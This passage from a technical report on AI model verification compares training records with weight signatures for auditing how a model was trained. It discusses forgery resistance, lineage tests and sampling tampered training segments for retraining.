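| | Training record | Signature of a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Up to about a fifth more training time in recent systems, plus storage and retraining | Often minutes to measure, but reference models or reruns to interpret |
| Access | Data, code, settings, checkpoints and suitable hardware | Final weights, and often the base model |
| Secrecy | The auditor sees almost everything, unless a secure facility or zero-knowledge proof prevents it | The auditor sees the weights but not the data |
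| Resistance to forgery | Strong for large changes if the developer committed in advance, weaker for small ones | Fairly strong for lineage, largely untested for training regime |
| Models already released | Only if the developer kept a record | Any model whose weights are available |

Training records also allow much more precise checks. An auditor who reruns a segment of training tests the data, the algorithm and the learning rate together, whereas no signature has verified any of these in detail for a model of unknown origin. If a developer is willing to cooperate and has not yet started training, there is little reason to rely on a signature rather than a record.

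For models already released, a developer can still produce old checkpoints after an accusation, as Upstage did at its verification meeting, and an auditor could retrain segments and check memorisation. But if the developer deposited no hashes during training, it could have prepared the checkpoints later, and it cannot add a seed based on the dataset once training is over. Partial records are still useful. EleutherAI's published data order was enough to expose a probable mistake in its own description of a Pythia model.

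A company that sells access to a closed model usually guards its weights as closely as its training data, so measuring a signature in the weights and checking training records both require access to guarded information. If the company will let an auditor measure the signature at a secure facility, it could also have a few segments of the training rerun there, provided that it kept the records.

### Signatures as consistency checks

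Signatures can help connect a training record to the model the developer released. A hash is best if the released file is supposed to be identical to the last checkpoint. However, developers often compress a model before release, which changes the hash, while many lineage fingerprints survive compression. The auditor can also test whether the released model descends from the declared starting weights, as Tong's group did with small models. Either lineage test could expose a developer that submits an honest record of one run and releases a model from another. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet prevent this. Neither test would detect a secret branch of the declared run, because the branch has the same lineage.

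If the released model differs from the last recorded checkpoint, the auditor can compute ΔW between them to look for training after the record ended. TRACE could then test whether the change resembles harmful fine-tuning, if the auditor has a suitable reference bank. An independence test on the declared starting weights could reveal training before the record began by showing that the weights came from a known public model. Signatures are much less useful for detecting training alongside the declared run, because a model taught by a secret teacher contains none of the teacher's weights.

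A signature might also help the auditor decide which segments to retrain. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, the developer tampered with 10, and the auditor can retrain only 20. A random choice of 20 would include at least one tampered segment about 18 per cent of the time. If a signature narrowed the search to 100 segments that included 8 of the 10, a random choice of 20 from those would include one about 84 per cent of the time.

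Nobody has measured whether connectivity signatures are that good at picking out tampered segments. They would also have to work better than measuring the size of the weight change between checkpoints, which Choi and colleagues already use for this purpose and which takes almost no computation. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer might defeat that measure by secretly lowering the learning rate while training on undeclared data, so that the weights change less. A score such as TRACE, which depends on the direction of a change, not its size, might still flag the segment if its reference bank covers that kind of data.
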